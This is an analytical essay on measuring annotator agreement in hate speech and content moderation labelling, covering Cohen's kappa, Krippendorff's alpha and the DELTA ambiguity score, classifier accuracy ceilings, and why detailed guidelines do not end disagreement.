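Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if both annotators gave out labels at their usual rates but paid no attention to the items:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and kappa is the fraction of that amount the annotators achieved. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

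Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

If annotators disagree a quarter as often as chance would predict, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.75. Cohen's kappa suits two annotators who have both labelled every item. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can count a small difference on a severity scale as less of a disagreement than a large one.

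The two scores also calculate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each annotator's own label rates, while alpha pools everyone's labels. This makes little difference when annotators use each label at similar rates. But suppose a strict annotator prohibits all of 100 love scenes and a lenient one allows them all. Kappa is 0 because the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both zero. Alpha is about −1 because the annotators never agree, while labels drawn at random from the pool, which is half "allowed" and half "prohibited", would match about half the time.

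### How the sample changes the score

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items under the same rule. Both correctly label the 850 items that are plainly allowed and the 50 that are plainly prohibited. The other 100 are borderline, and each annotator decides them by flipping a coin. They will agree on about 50 of these, so they agree on about 950 items in all, or 95%.

Each annotator prohibits the 50 plain violations and half of the borderline items, about 100 items in all, or 10% of the total. Two people who prohibit 10% of items at random would both allow an item 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both prohibit it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. With observed agreement of 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72.

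The same annotators can get very different scores under the same rule if someone changes the mix of items.

| Plainly allowed | Plainly prohibited | Borderline | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 50 | 100 | 95% | 82% | 0.72 |
| 895 | 5 | 100 | 95% | 90% | 0.52 |
| 450 | 450 | 100 | 95% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

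A kappa score depends on the sample as well as on the rule. Researchers who deliberately fill a test set with hard items will get a low score even if the rule is clear in nearly every case that arises in practice. A company could raise its score from 0.72 to 0.90 by adding clear violations to the test set, without changing its guideline. To interpret a published kappa, a reader needs to know how the researchers chose the items and how often the annotators used each label.

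When one label is very common, kappa can be low despite high raw agreement, which statisticians call the kappa paradox or prevalence paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, ratings of the form of summaries were identical 78.6% of the time, yet kappa was −0.11. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0 on some sets of items where one annotator gave every item the same label. Kappa is 0 in such cases because observed agreement equals expected agreement. If one annotator always answers "correct" and the other does so 95% of the time, for example, both are 95%.

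Some researchers also report AC1, a score devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet that estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. For two labels, kappa's estimate rises as one label becomes dominant, while AC1's falls. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) had three crowd workers judge each of several thousand tweets, about 14% of which turned out to be hateful. Raw agreement was 72%. A version of kappa for more than two annotators gave 0.16, while AC1 gave 0.58. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 67% by kappa's estimate and 33% by AC1's.

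AC1 does not solve the problem, because it comes to 0.94 in the 1,000-item example even though the annotators were guessing on every difficult item. A study is more informative if it reports raw agreement, a chance-corrected score and the frequency of each label, and also reports agreement on the difficult items separately when there is an independent way to identify them.

### HateModerate's two alphas

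*HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a test set based on the 41 guidelines in Facebook's hate speech policy as of November 2022. For each guideline, a student searched existing datasets for hateful posts that matched it. Where there were too few, the students wrote more or generated them with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Other students then checked whether each example matched its guideline.

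The researchers also wanted harmless examples that a classifier might mistake for violations. They used software to find non-hateful sentences resembling the hateful ones and again generated extra examples where needed. Two students then judged whether each sentence was related to the guideline.

| | Hateful examples | Non-hateful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the checkers | Does it match the guideline? | Is it related to the guideline? |
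| Raw agreement | 89.64% | 91.15% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.521 | 0.808 |
| Expected disagreement (calculated) | About 22% | About 46% |
| Split between the two labels (calculated) | About 88% to 12% | About 64% to 36% |

Raw agreement differs by less than two percentage points, but the alphas are far apart. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the gap, which may come from how alpha is calculated. If the agreement figures count pairs of labels, the checkers disagreed on 10.36% of pairs for the hateful examples. An alpha of 0.521 means this was 47.9% of the disagreement expected by chance, so expected disagreement was about 22%. It would be that low if roughly 88% of the labels were the same. For the non-hateful examples, the same calculation gives a much more even split. Nearly equal amounts of disagreement therefore lower alpha more for the hateful examples, because chance alone would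 have produced much less disagreement there.

This is plausible because of how the researchers collected the examples. A person had already chosen most of the hateful examples to fit the guideline they illustrate, so checkers probably accepted most of them. Software chose many of the non-hateful ones by resemblance, which let in irrelevant sentences. For instance, it retrieved "Some men are sexist" for a guideline on comparing people to objects.

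The alpha of 0.521 measures the students' agreement on whether an example fits a particular guideline, not on whether it is hateful. The hateful and non-hateful labels came mostly from earlier datasets. The alphas must also describe the candidates before the final selection, because the researchers removed any example that even one checker rejected. The checkers therefore agree on every remaining example. Removing the rejected examples makes the test set cleaner but excludes many of the cases on which competent readers had disagreed.

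### Scoring the rule with DELTA

Kappa and alpha measure agreement in a set of labels, but a policy writer choosing between two wordings would like a score for each wording. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, October 2026) proposes such a score, called DELTA. The paper uses "ambiguity" broadly, for any feature of a rule that makes its application to cases uncertain or disputed.

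To calculate DELTA, researchers collect several rules on one subject, a list of cases and a pool of readers. They ask each reader whether the rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A reader who answers that the rule permits the case and does not prohibit it gets a value of 1, and one who gives the opposite answers gets 0. A reader who answers yes to both questions, or no to both, gets 0.5. The average of these values across readers is x̄, and the disagreement score for the case is

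4x̄(1 − x̄)

The formula comes from the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool will conflict, which is 2x̄(1 − x̄). That chance is at most one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. If 24 of 30 readers say the rule permits a case and the other six say the rule prohibits it, x̄ is 0.8 and the case scores 0.64. The rule's DELTA score is the average over all the cases.

A case can score 1 because readers disagree with each other or because each of them is undecided. Suppose 30 annotators apply the ban on malicious comparisons to animals to the history teacher's handout. If 15 allow it and 15 prohibit it, the score is 1. If none of the 30 can decide, it is also 1. Dong and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts that add up to the total:

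- one reader's indecision, which is four times the average of x(1 − x), where x is each reader's own value
- difference between readers, which is four times the variance of x, a measure of how far the readers' values spread around their average

If ten annotators allow the handout, ten prohibit it and ten are undecided, the total is again 1, with one third from indecision and two thirds from disagreement between annotators. The split is useful because an undecided annotator may only need more context, while annotators with firm, opposite verdicts may need to discuss the case or ask someone to rule on it.

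The researchers tested DELTA on 20 university speech policies that they wrote themselves. Some were precise, such as a ban on expression that is both directed at inciting imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. Others were platitudes, such as "The university affirms its commitment to truth." The 20 cases came from real campus controversies. In one, a psychology professor was asked in class about a football player's protests against police violence and said she "would kill him". Thirty people, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged the cases under each policy. Each participant handled only two policies, so the study needed about 300 people.

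Recruiting 300 people for every draft would be expensive, so the researchers also had language models play readers with different identities and concerns. The simulated readers' ranking of the policies had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human readers' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the simulation puts about two out of three pairs of policies in the same order as people do. This might help a policy writer find drafts that need a closer look, but the correlation is too weak for the simulation to replace human readers. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well.

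The researchers also wrote ten policies that sounded vague but that two opposed groups of readers would judge the same way, and ten that sounded concrete but would divide them. DELTA with simulated readers ranked the ten vague-sounding policies as the least ambiguous, while direct ratings by a model produced nearly the reverse order. The test was designed to expose the weakness of direct ratings, so it shows little about how well DELTA would handle policies designed to mislead it, but it does show that wording that sounds exact can still depend on a disputed term.

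DELTA scores are comparable only for rules tested on the same cases with similar readers. The sample affects DELTA the same way it affects kappa. If many annotators flipped coins on the borderline items in the earlier example, each of those items would score close to 1 and each plain item 0, so the rule would score about 0.1 on the 1,000 items and 0.5 on the set with 50 plainly allowed, 50 plainly prohibited and 100 borderline items. DELTA also cannot measure Waismann's kind of open texture directly, since nobody can put a case on the list before thinking of it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss cases that no policy author would have anticipated.

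The comparison with humans covers only one subject, one country and one kind of diversity (party affiliation). It is unknown how well simulated readers would predict disagreement about erotica or about an Arabic word for "martyr".

Content policies pose a further difficulty. If a rule does not address a case, readers may answer that the rule neither permits nor prohibits it, and the case then scores 1. But many content policies list only what they forbid, and an annotator would treat anything outside the list as allowed. For such a policy, a high score from indecision may mean only that the case is unrelated to the rule.

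### The highest accuracy a classifier can show

No classifier can match both annotators when they give the same item opposite labels. If 80% of annotators would prohibit an item, a classifier does best by prohibiting it, which matches a randomly chosen annotator 80% of the time. If annotators are evenly divided, either label matches 50% of the time. The highest possible accuracy on a test set is the average of these figures over all its items. In the earlier example, this maximum is 95% on the 1,000 items, 75% on the set of 200 and 50% on the borderline items alone.

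In that example the ceiling equals raw agreement, but it can also be higher, contrary to a common assumption. If annotators split 80% to 20% on an item, two of them will agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while the best classifier will match one of them 80% of the time. Low agreement therefore limits accuracy, but in this case to 80% rather than 68%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed in a large set of simulations that a model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other.

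Researchers usually take a majority vote on each item and treat the winning label as correct, so published accuracy figures often hide the limit that disagreement between annotators places on accuracy. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated the size of this effect. They imagined a classifier that always predicts the majority label, which would score 100% on an ordinary test, and compared its predictions with the labels of individual annotators.

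Some of those labels are slips, so the researchers tried to estimate the label each annotator would give most often if asked repeatedly. One of their datasets contained about 100,000 cases where a person had labelled the same online comment more than once. If an annotator departs from their usual label with probability p, two of their labels will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). In one heavily disputed group of comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies that about 17.6% of their labels were not their usual ones. The researchers corrected for this and recalculated the ideal classifier's scores.

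| Task | Ideal classifier's score against individual annotators |
|---|---|
| Deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses | 99.7% accuracy |
| Rating web pages for adult content | 79.5% accuracy |
| Judging whether climate articles are credible | 62.6% accuracy |
| Finding toxic comments | 49.4% of "toxic" judgments caught; 77.4% of flags matched |

The toxicity result is low because many comments struck only a minority of annotators as toxic. The ideal classifier follows the majority and lets these comments through, so it misses every "toxic" judgment about them. A real classifier that caught 82.7% of toxic comments by the usual measure caught only 49.9% by this measure. For adult content, removing the estimated slips raised the ideal classifier's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, so nearly all the disagreement seems to reflect settled opinions.

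These figures are estimates, and the correction for slips is imperfect. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, so their usual label was fairly clear. The correction closed only about 27% of the gap between accuracy calculated from single labels and from usual labels.

More recent work confirms that the ceiling exists but is hard to estimate. Most datasets have only a few labels per item, and three annotators can easily agree by chance. If the wider population divides 80% to 20% on an item, three annotators will be unanimous 52% of the time, and the item will look clear when it isn't. Annotators' mistakes have the opposite effect, making clear items look disputed. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, applied several estimation methods to a classifier that labels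 emotions in text. The estimated share of its errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the ceiling, so at least some of the methods overstate the unavoidable error. The only conclusion that held up in all the checks was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

Inoshita ran a similar analysis on offensive language, using about 10,750 posts with five labels each. A publicly available classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 33.2% of the time. On the cautious estimate, about 41% of these disagreements were unavoidable, while other methods put the share above 60%. Five labels per post are not enough to tell which figure is right.

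The ceiling limits how closely a classifier can match a particular group of annotators, given the guideline they used and the information they had. If the developer decides the borderline cases and records its rulings as the correct labels, a classifier that learns those rulings could in principle reach 100% accuracy. Its labels would still differ from the judgments of many annotators, and probably of many users.

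An overall accuracy figure can also hide where a classifier fails. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on nearly half of the posts. The researchers trained three classifiers from BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by current standards. All three were about 69% accurate overall, but 80% to 83% accurate on posts where the annotators had agreed and only 55% to 58% accurate on the others. Stronger models might do better on both groups. Part of the gap may also arise because the disputed posts are harder to understand, apart from any dispute about the label.

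Training on majority votes also made a classifier more confident in its mistakes. On posts where the annotators were divided between "hate speech" and "offensive", the classifier trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 71% in its wrong answers, compared with 49.5% for a version trained on each annotator's labels separately. The second version was less accurate on these posts, but its lower confidence would make it easier to pick out doubtful cases for human review.

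## Why detailed guidelines do not end disagreement

An agreement score shows how often annotators disagree, but the remedy depends on why they do. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, asked three people with training in law or criminology whether various tweets could be prosecuted as hate speech. One tweet read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two of the experts thought the demand did not necessarily have a racial motive, while the third considered it prosecutable. Annotators working from a company's policy could split over the same tweet for different reasons. They might disagree about whether a demand can be an "attack", or one of them might have misread the tweet.

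### Five causes of disagreement

| Cause | How it could affect the deportation tweet | What a longer guideline can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | One annotator thinks "attack" includes calls for expulsion, while another thinks it means only insults | Settle the question, if the policy writer has thought of it |
| Missing facts | The tweet does not show who "them" refers to | Tell annotators what to assume, but not supply the fact |
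| Thresholds of degree | The annotators differ over how hostile a demand must be | Set a cut-off and give examples on both sides of it |
| Moral disagreement | One annotator wants people to be free to demand any immigration policy, while another wants to protect people from calls for their expulsion | Choose a side and ask annotators to apply it |
| Error and fatigue | A tired annotator overlooks an exception | Very little, and extra length may make it worse |

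Several causes of disagreement can affect the same item. For example, annotators who do not know whom a tweet is about have to guess, and may imagine convicted criminals or a neighbour's family depending on their politics. The resulting disagreement looks moral, although it arises from a missing fact.

### Separating language from morals

A supervisor can find out whether a dispute is about language or morals by checking whether the annotators still differ once they share the facts and the definition. The supervisor would first tell both annotators when the user posted the tweet and what conversation it belonged to. The annotators would then agree on a definition, for example that any call to expel people because of their nationality is an attack. If they now choose the same label, they had disagreed about the facts or the wording. If they still choose different labels after a second look,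 they probably disagree about what a policy should forbid.

The shared definition must avoid evaluative words such as "dehumanising" as far as possible, because annotators may agree on the word without agreeing on what it means.

People also choose definitions for moral reasons. An annotator who wants the tweet to stay up may sincerely argue for a narrow reading of "attack". It therefore helps to ask separately whether the rule covers the tweet and whether it should. An annotator who thinks the rule covers the tweet but shouldn't has understood the rule and objects to it.

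A dispute about degree can also remain after the test. The supervisor can check for one by asking both annotators to rank ten tweets by hostility. If their rankings match, they disagree only about where to draw the line, and a cut-off would settle the dispute. If one annotator ranks the deportation tweet near the top and the other ranks it near the bottom, a cut-off will not help much, because they mean different things by hostility.

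### What a definition changes

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 internet users to judge 20 German tweets about Europe's refugee crisis. Twenty-five participants saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. All participants said whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was.

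Participants who saw no definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. Among those who saw Twitter's rule, both figures were 32.6%, and they answered the two questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases. The rule seems to have changed what people were willing to ban, although some participants may just have treated the two questions as one.

But the definition did not make participants agree more. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and it was not consistently higher for those who had seen the rule. The two groups also found largely the same tweets hateful, with a correlation of 0.90 between their shares of "yes" votes for each tweet. Twitter's rule forbade users to "directly attack" people because of their race, religion, or other characteristics, but it did not explain what an attack was, so participants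 probably relied on the opinions they already had.

Ross and colleagues had the same difficulty earlier, when six annotators familiar with the published definitions labelled a larger set of tweets and reached an alpha of only 0.38. The later experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit from a definition, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested much longer guidance. They gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators in the United Kingdom. One group said whether they personally found each tweet hateful. The other two said whether it met the criteria for hate speech. One of these had detailed guidelines, and the other had only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it.

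| Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Chance agreement (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 | About 67% |
| One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | About 68% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | About 71% |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators, corrected for chance. The one-sentence definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions, which fits the earlier German result. The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. The mix of labels cannot explain much of this increase, because agreement expected by chance was similar in all three groups.

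The researchers had also made the task hard on purpose by including only tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. Those annotators had worked from a brief definition and an explanatory paragraph. Many of the tweets were evidently doubtful only because the annotators had no detailed rule. This is good evidence that unclear wording causes a large share of disagreement and that a longer guideline can remove that share.

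Revising a guideline that annotators already understand may do little to increase agreement. For *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (de Gibert, Perez and colleagues, 2018), three of the researchers used a draft guideline to label 1,144 sentences from Stormfront, a large white-nationalist website. They discussed their labels, revised the draft and then labelled another 1,018 sentences. Raw agreement was 91.03% before the revision and 90.97% after it, while the average Cohen's kappa rose from 0.614 to 0.627.

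The two figures do not isolate the effect of the revision, because the second batch contained different sentences and the researchers had added a fourth label. If the new sentences were harder, the better guideline may have offset the added difficulty. The three colleagues were also writing the rules together, so they probably already shared most of what they could have learned from a guideline, while the annotators in the British experiment had much more to learn.

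### Facts that a guideline cannot supply

The Stormfront annotators used a tool that showed the whole post and, on request, earlier messages in the thread. They asked for earlier messages for 22.7% of the sentences they labelled as hate, compared with 8% of the others. They usually asked because they did not recognise some slang or could not tell whom an insult was aimed at. A glossary in the guidelines can explain slang but cannot tell annotators whom a particular user meant.

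The researchers added the fourth label for a related problem, sentences that are hateful only in combination. In one post, a user described something as disgusting, remarked that a woman seemed to have African ancestry, and then called the situation wrong. None of the three sentences was hateful by itself under the guideline, but together they were. The label let the researchers record this without marking each sentence as hateful.

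Experts also disagreed about the deportation tweet. The one who found it prosecutable had considered its date, the political climate and the allusion to a wall on the border between the United States and Mexico. Anyone can look these up, so the question was whether to consider them at all. Korre and colleagues conclude that guidelines should specify whether political background counts. That would help, though annotators with the same instructions could still draw different conclusions from the same background.

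Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested whether missing facts and differences of opinion need different treatments. Annotators marked a range on a scale to rate the toxicity of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. A wide range meant that the annotator was unsure. Narrow ranges far apart meant that two annotators were each fairly sure but disagreed. The disagreement score accounted for wide ranges being more likely to overlap by chance.

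The researchers then tried two remedies on the same 50 comments, with new annotators each time. One group also saw the message each comment replied to. Another group received five extra guidelines drawn from live discussions between annotators who disagreed. The added context reduced uncertainty by 25.7% for the tenth of comments with the most uncertainty. The extra guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the tenth with the most disagreement. The other remedy had no statistically significant effect in either case.

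The percentages are rough, because a tenth of 50 comments is only five and about five people rated each comment under each condition. Scores chosen for being extreme also tend to move back toward the average when someone measures them again. Comparing the two remedies partly controls for this, because both involved a new measurement.

When all 50 comments came with context, annotators became more certain, but disagreement rose by 3.54%. The increase was not statistically significant by the researchers' threshold and may be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that context may have brought out different ideas of what toxicity means. For example, two people who are unsure about an isolated remark may both mark the middle of the scale, then move in opposite directions once they learn that it answered an insult, because only one of them thinks the provocation excuses it.

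The new guidelines had no significant effect across all the comments, and their wording helps to explain why. One read, "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." An annotator applying this to "Deport them all!" would still have to decide whether the tweet is about a policy or about people. Another was that condescending statements were likely to be toxic, but it included no explanation of how to recognise condescension. These guidelines are examples of Hart's rules about rules, since each settled the comment that prompted it but left room for disagreement about the next.

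### Thresholds that survive expert reading

Statutes are usually drafted more carefully than annotation guidelines, and their readers often have years of training. The three experts in the prosecution study read the hate speech laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom in English and applied each law to 100 tweets that crowd workers had already labelled as hateful.

| Law | All three say prosecutable | Experts split | All three say not prosecutable | Average kappa |
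|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 48 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Italy | 9 | 33 | 58 | 0.42 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 33 | 59 | 0.43 |

The experts split on about a third of the tweets under Italian and British law and on nearly half under Greek law. Korre and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the main test, whether a tweet incited violence because of a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Incitement is partly a matter of degree, because a sentence can make violence slightly or much more likely. The experts had to estimate that effect from a short text, without knowing who would read it or what else the user had posted.

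Three people are too few to show how lawyers would decide, and one of them was still a master's student. They also faced a harder question than most annotators do, because a court may excuse a tweet that fits the words of a statute. Still, the low scores count against the idea that better-qualified annotators would agree if given a carefully written text.

A guideline can replace a vague threshold with a sharper one. It could forbid all calls for violence, so that annotators would not have to predict whether a call is likely to succeed. It could also list examples in order of severity, such as "they should leave", "make them leave" and "drive them out with sticks", and mark where the forbidden ones begin. Annotators would still have to decide where new statements belong on the list, and "show them the door" might fit in more than one place.

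People in different countries also place the threshold for sexual content differently. Röttger and colleagues describe a study of eight countries in which views on how harmful sexually explicit language is varied strongly, although people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. A worldwide guideline can set one cut-off for explicit language, but annotators in some countries will find it strange and will have to keep correcting their first impression.

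### Values and background

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset for studying differences between annotators, made up of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. Its 123 annotators were recruited in the United States across ethnic groups, age groups and genders, and each judged the chatbot's last answer in every conversation. They answered 16 questions about each answer, covering harm, bias, misinformation, political opinions and other policy violations. A yes to any question counted as a judgment that the answer was unsafe.

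The chatbot is several generations out of date, but the disagreement about its answers is still instructive. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five more experts checked the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations the experts found the answer unsafe and the crowd found it safe, and in 4% the reverse was true.

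This does not prove that experts have stricter morals. They belonged to the team that writes the guidelines and supervises safety evaluations, so they knew what each question was meant to detect. For example, the company might consider it unsafe for a chatbot to take sides in politics, while an ordinary reader sees a harmless opinion. The 34% therefore reflects differences in both values and knowledge of the policy. An experiment could separate the two by training some of the crowd as thoroughly as the experts and comparing the labels again.

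The evidence on annotators' background is also less direct than it seems. Aroyo and colleagues report how much annotators within each ethnic group agreed with one another. Latino annotators agreed most by one measure, while white annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators least by two others. These results don't show that the groups' verdicts differed, since two groups can each agree internally and still reach the same verdicts.

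Studies that compare verdicts give clearer evidence. Röttger and colleagues summarise work in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In another study, young adults and people who identified as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate randomly chosen comments as toxic. These differences may reflect knowledge as well as values. Someone who grew up with a dialect knows which of its expressions are affectionate, and an outsider could learn this from a good guideline.

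People can apply a rule they dislike, as judges and referees often do, so a guideline can produce agreement between annotators without settling their moral disagreement. In the British experiment, people in the groups without detailed guidelines judged the tweets differently from one another, but annotators with such guidelines gave matching labels in more than nine comparisons out of ten. Their instructions were to disregard their personal feelings, and most seem to have done so.

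Annotators' personal opinions still have some influence under detailed guidelines. Röttger and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompts written to counter racial bias reduced it but did not eliminate it. Opinions have more influence where the guideline does not cover a case or uses words such as "malicious". Annotators who think a rule is seriously wrong may also look for reasons why it does not apply.

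### Mistakes and the burden of long instructions

Annotators who rush create disagreement that has nothing to do with the policy or with anyone's values. Aroyo and colleagues discarded the work of 19 of their 123 annotators, about 15%, because some had worked suspiciously fast and some had given every conversation the same label. The median time for reading a conversation and answering all the questions was two minutes.

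Careful work takes much longer. The experts who applied the three hate speech laws needed about ten hours for 100 tweets, including three hours to read and summarise the laws. They also looked up other legal material, slang, hashtags and abbreviations. A company with millions of items could not give each one this much attention.

Longer guidelines are harder to use. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of instructions that a Facebook whistleblower shared in 2021. A moderator who has a minute for each post cannot search 300 pages, so they work from memory. Each exception that a policy writer adds to resolve a real doubt also gives the moderator more to remember. Beyond some length, a guideline may cause as many mistakes as it prevents, though none of these experiments shows what that length is.

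Chen and Zhang, who studied toxicity ratings, also tested guidelines for rating how similar two words are. Six new guidelines reduced disagreement on the most disputed word pairs by 22.2% but made annotators less certain about those pairs. The researchers suspect that the guidelines gave annotators more factors to consider. Some of the annotators' earlier confidence presumably came from not having thought of those factors.

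Records of real moderation also contain many mistakes. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed five years of logs from 24 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers do most of the moderating. The logs record 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, all made before December 2022. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning at least two moderators made opposite decisions about it.

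Many of these disputes involved an automated moderator rather than two people weighing the same rule. Automated moderators, often simple word filters, made 44% of all decisions. When one of them acted first in a disputed case, it removed the item 95% of the time, and a person typically restored it. The share of disputes purely between people is unclear. It is 54% in one breakdown, but in another only 8% of disputes began and ended with a human decision, as every purely human dispute must.

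One in seven is therefore a poor estimate of how often human readers disagree. The figure includes corrections of crude software, which inflates it. But moderators do not routinely review each other's decisions, so many potential disagreements never appear in the logs. The communities were also unusual, since they had chosen to publish their logs and mostly discussed politics or other controversial subjects.

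Moderators recorded trolling as the reason in almost 10% of disputed cases but only about 5% of undisputed ones. Trolling is largely defined by intent, since the same silly question may come from a troll or a newcomer. Brigading, in which users arrive together from elsewhere to disrupt a discussion, was also more common in disputed cases. A moderator who sees only one comment can't easily tell whether its author arrived as part of a group.

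Alipour and colleagues also found that moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had on average served 51 days longer than that colleague. They take this as a sign that experienced moderators correct less experienced ones. That may be so, but a reversal does not show that the later decision was better. Senior volunteers may prevail because others defer to them, and the difference in experience is small for people who may have served for years.

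### How some studies reach a kappa above 0.8

Some studies find high agreement. *Hate-Speech Detection in Roman-Urdu* (Khan, Shahzad and Malik, 2021) reports a kappa of 0.872 for tweets in Urdu written with Latin letters. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (Usman, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.821 for more than 10,000 tweets in English, Urdu and Spanish. Both scores are much higher than those in the Stormfront and prosecution studies.

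The Roman Urdu project had two annotators, one of whom was an author of the paper. They refined the guidelines over several rounds to raise agreement, then independently labelled 500 tweets as hostile or neutral and agreed on 96%. The researchers had already removed emojis, replies, retweets and messages that ran over several tweets. Annotators had to judge each sentence without its context, and an early version of the guidelines classed hostile remarks as neutral if they identified their target only by a pronoun, so two annotators could readily agree that "Deport them all!" was neutral.

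The high score also came from the easier of two questions. When the annotators had to separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, they agreed on 91 out of 100, and kappa fell to 0.714. Both called 15 of these tweets hateful, and only one of them did so for another 9. A company that bans hate speech but allows offensive language has to answer this harder question.

Usman and colleagues avoided much of that difficulty because their guidelines counted hostility, insults, slurs and mockery as hateful, with no general requirement that the target be a protected group. Their examples include an obscene wish for the death of unnamed people who had ruined everything, labelled hateful, and a complaint that life is a mess, labelled non-hateful. They collected tweets using keywords that included strong swear words as well as "hope" and "thanks", so many of the tweets were probably this easy to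 tell apart. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators, who did have to check for a protected target, agreed only moderately.

In the trilingual project, three native speakers labelled the tweets in each language after joint training, and they met regularly to resolve discrepancies. Such meetings can create a shared practice, but if annotators changed any labels in them before the researchers calculated kappa, the score would partly measure how well they reached compromises.

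The balance of labels also had a large effect on kappa. Almost half of the tweets in the trilingual dataset were hateful, so chance agreement was about 50%, and a kappa of 0.821 implies raw agreement of about 91%. The Stormfront annotators also agreed about 91% of the time, but their kappa was only about 0.62 because most of the sentences they labeled were harmless, which made chance agreement much higher. The difference between the two kappas is therefore weak evidence of which guideline was clearer.

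However, annotators can also reach high agreement on difficult items. The 20 British annotators reached 0.78 on tweets that the researchers had chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. A narrow definition can also be a reasonable choice. If a company wants to forbid only explicit insults, annotators who agree about explicit insults are doing what it needs, but their agreement does not show that people agree about hate speech in any broader sense.

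### Is disagreement error or information?

Researchers differ on how to treat the disagreement between annotators that remains. The traditional view is that it is error, because annotators should be interchangeable, and that a dataset on which they differ is unreliable. Ross and colleagues cite Krippendorff's recommendation that alpha, his measure of agreement, should reach at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm. None of the groups of annotators in their study came close to either threshold.

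The opposing view is that conflicting labels contain information about people's outlooks, which is lost in a majority vote. Korre and colleagues argue that all three of their experts may be right about a tweet, so they converted the split verdicts into a four-step scale. A tweet that two experts considered prosecutable became "likely prosecutable".

Röttger and colleagues argue that how to treat disagreement between annotators depends on what the labels are for. Researchers studying how the public sees hate speech should invite annotators' own opinions and treat disagreement as a finding. But a company that wants a classifier to enforce its policy should discourage personal opinions and treat disagreement as a sign that somebody misapplied the guideline or that the guideline needs work. Many datasets follow neither approach consistently, so their labels mix opinion with policy and are hard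 to use for either purpose.

This is sensible advice, but a developer with a clear purpose can still have trouble interpreting a split. Under the detailed guidelines, two annotators' labels differed in about 6.3% of comparisons. That figure could come from a single dissenter among 20 annotators on roughly 126 of the 200 tweets, or from an even split on about 24 tweets. Scattered lone dissenters would suggest slips or personal quirks, while even splits would suggest borderline cases or gaps in the guideline.

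Researchers can use individual labels to distinguish sincere disagreement from carelessness. If every new group of annotators disagrees about the same tweets, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Repeated labels from the same person, which Gordon and colleagues used to estimate slips, can also help. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from mistakes and badly designed questions in their own data.

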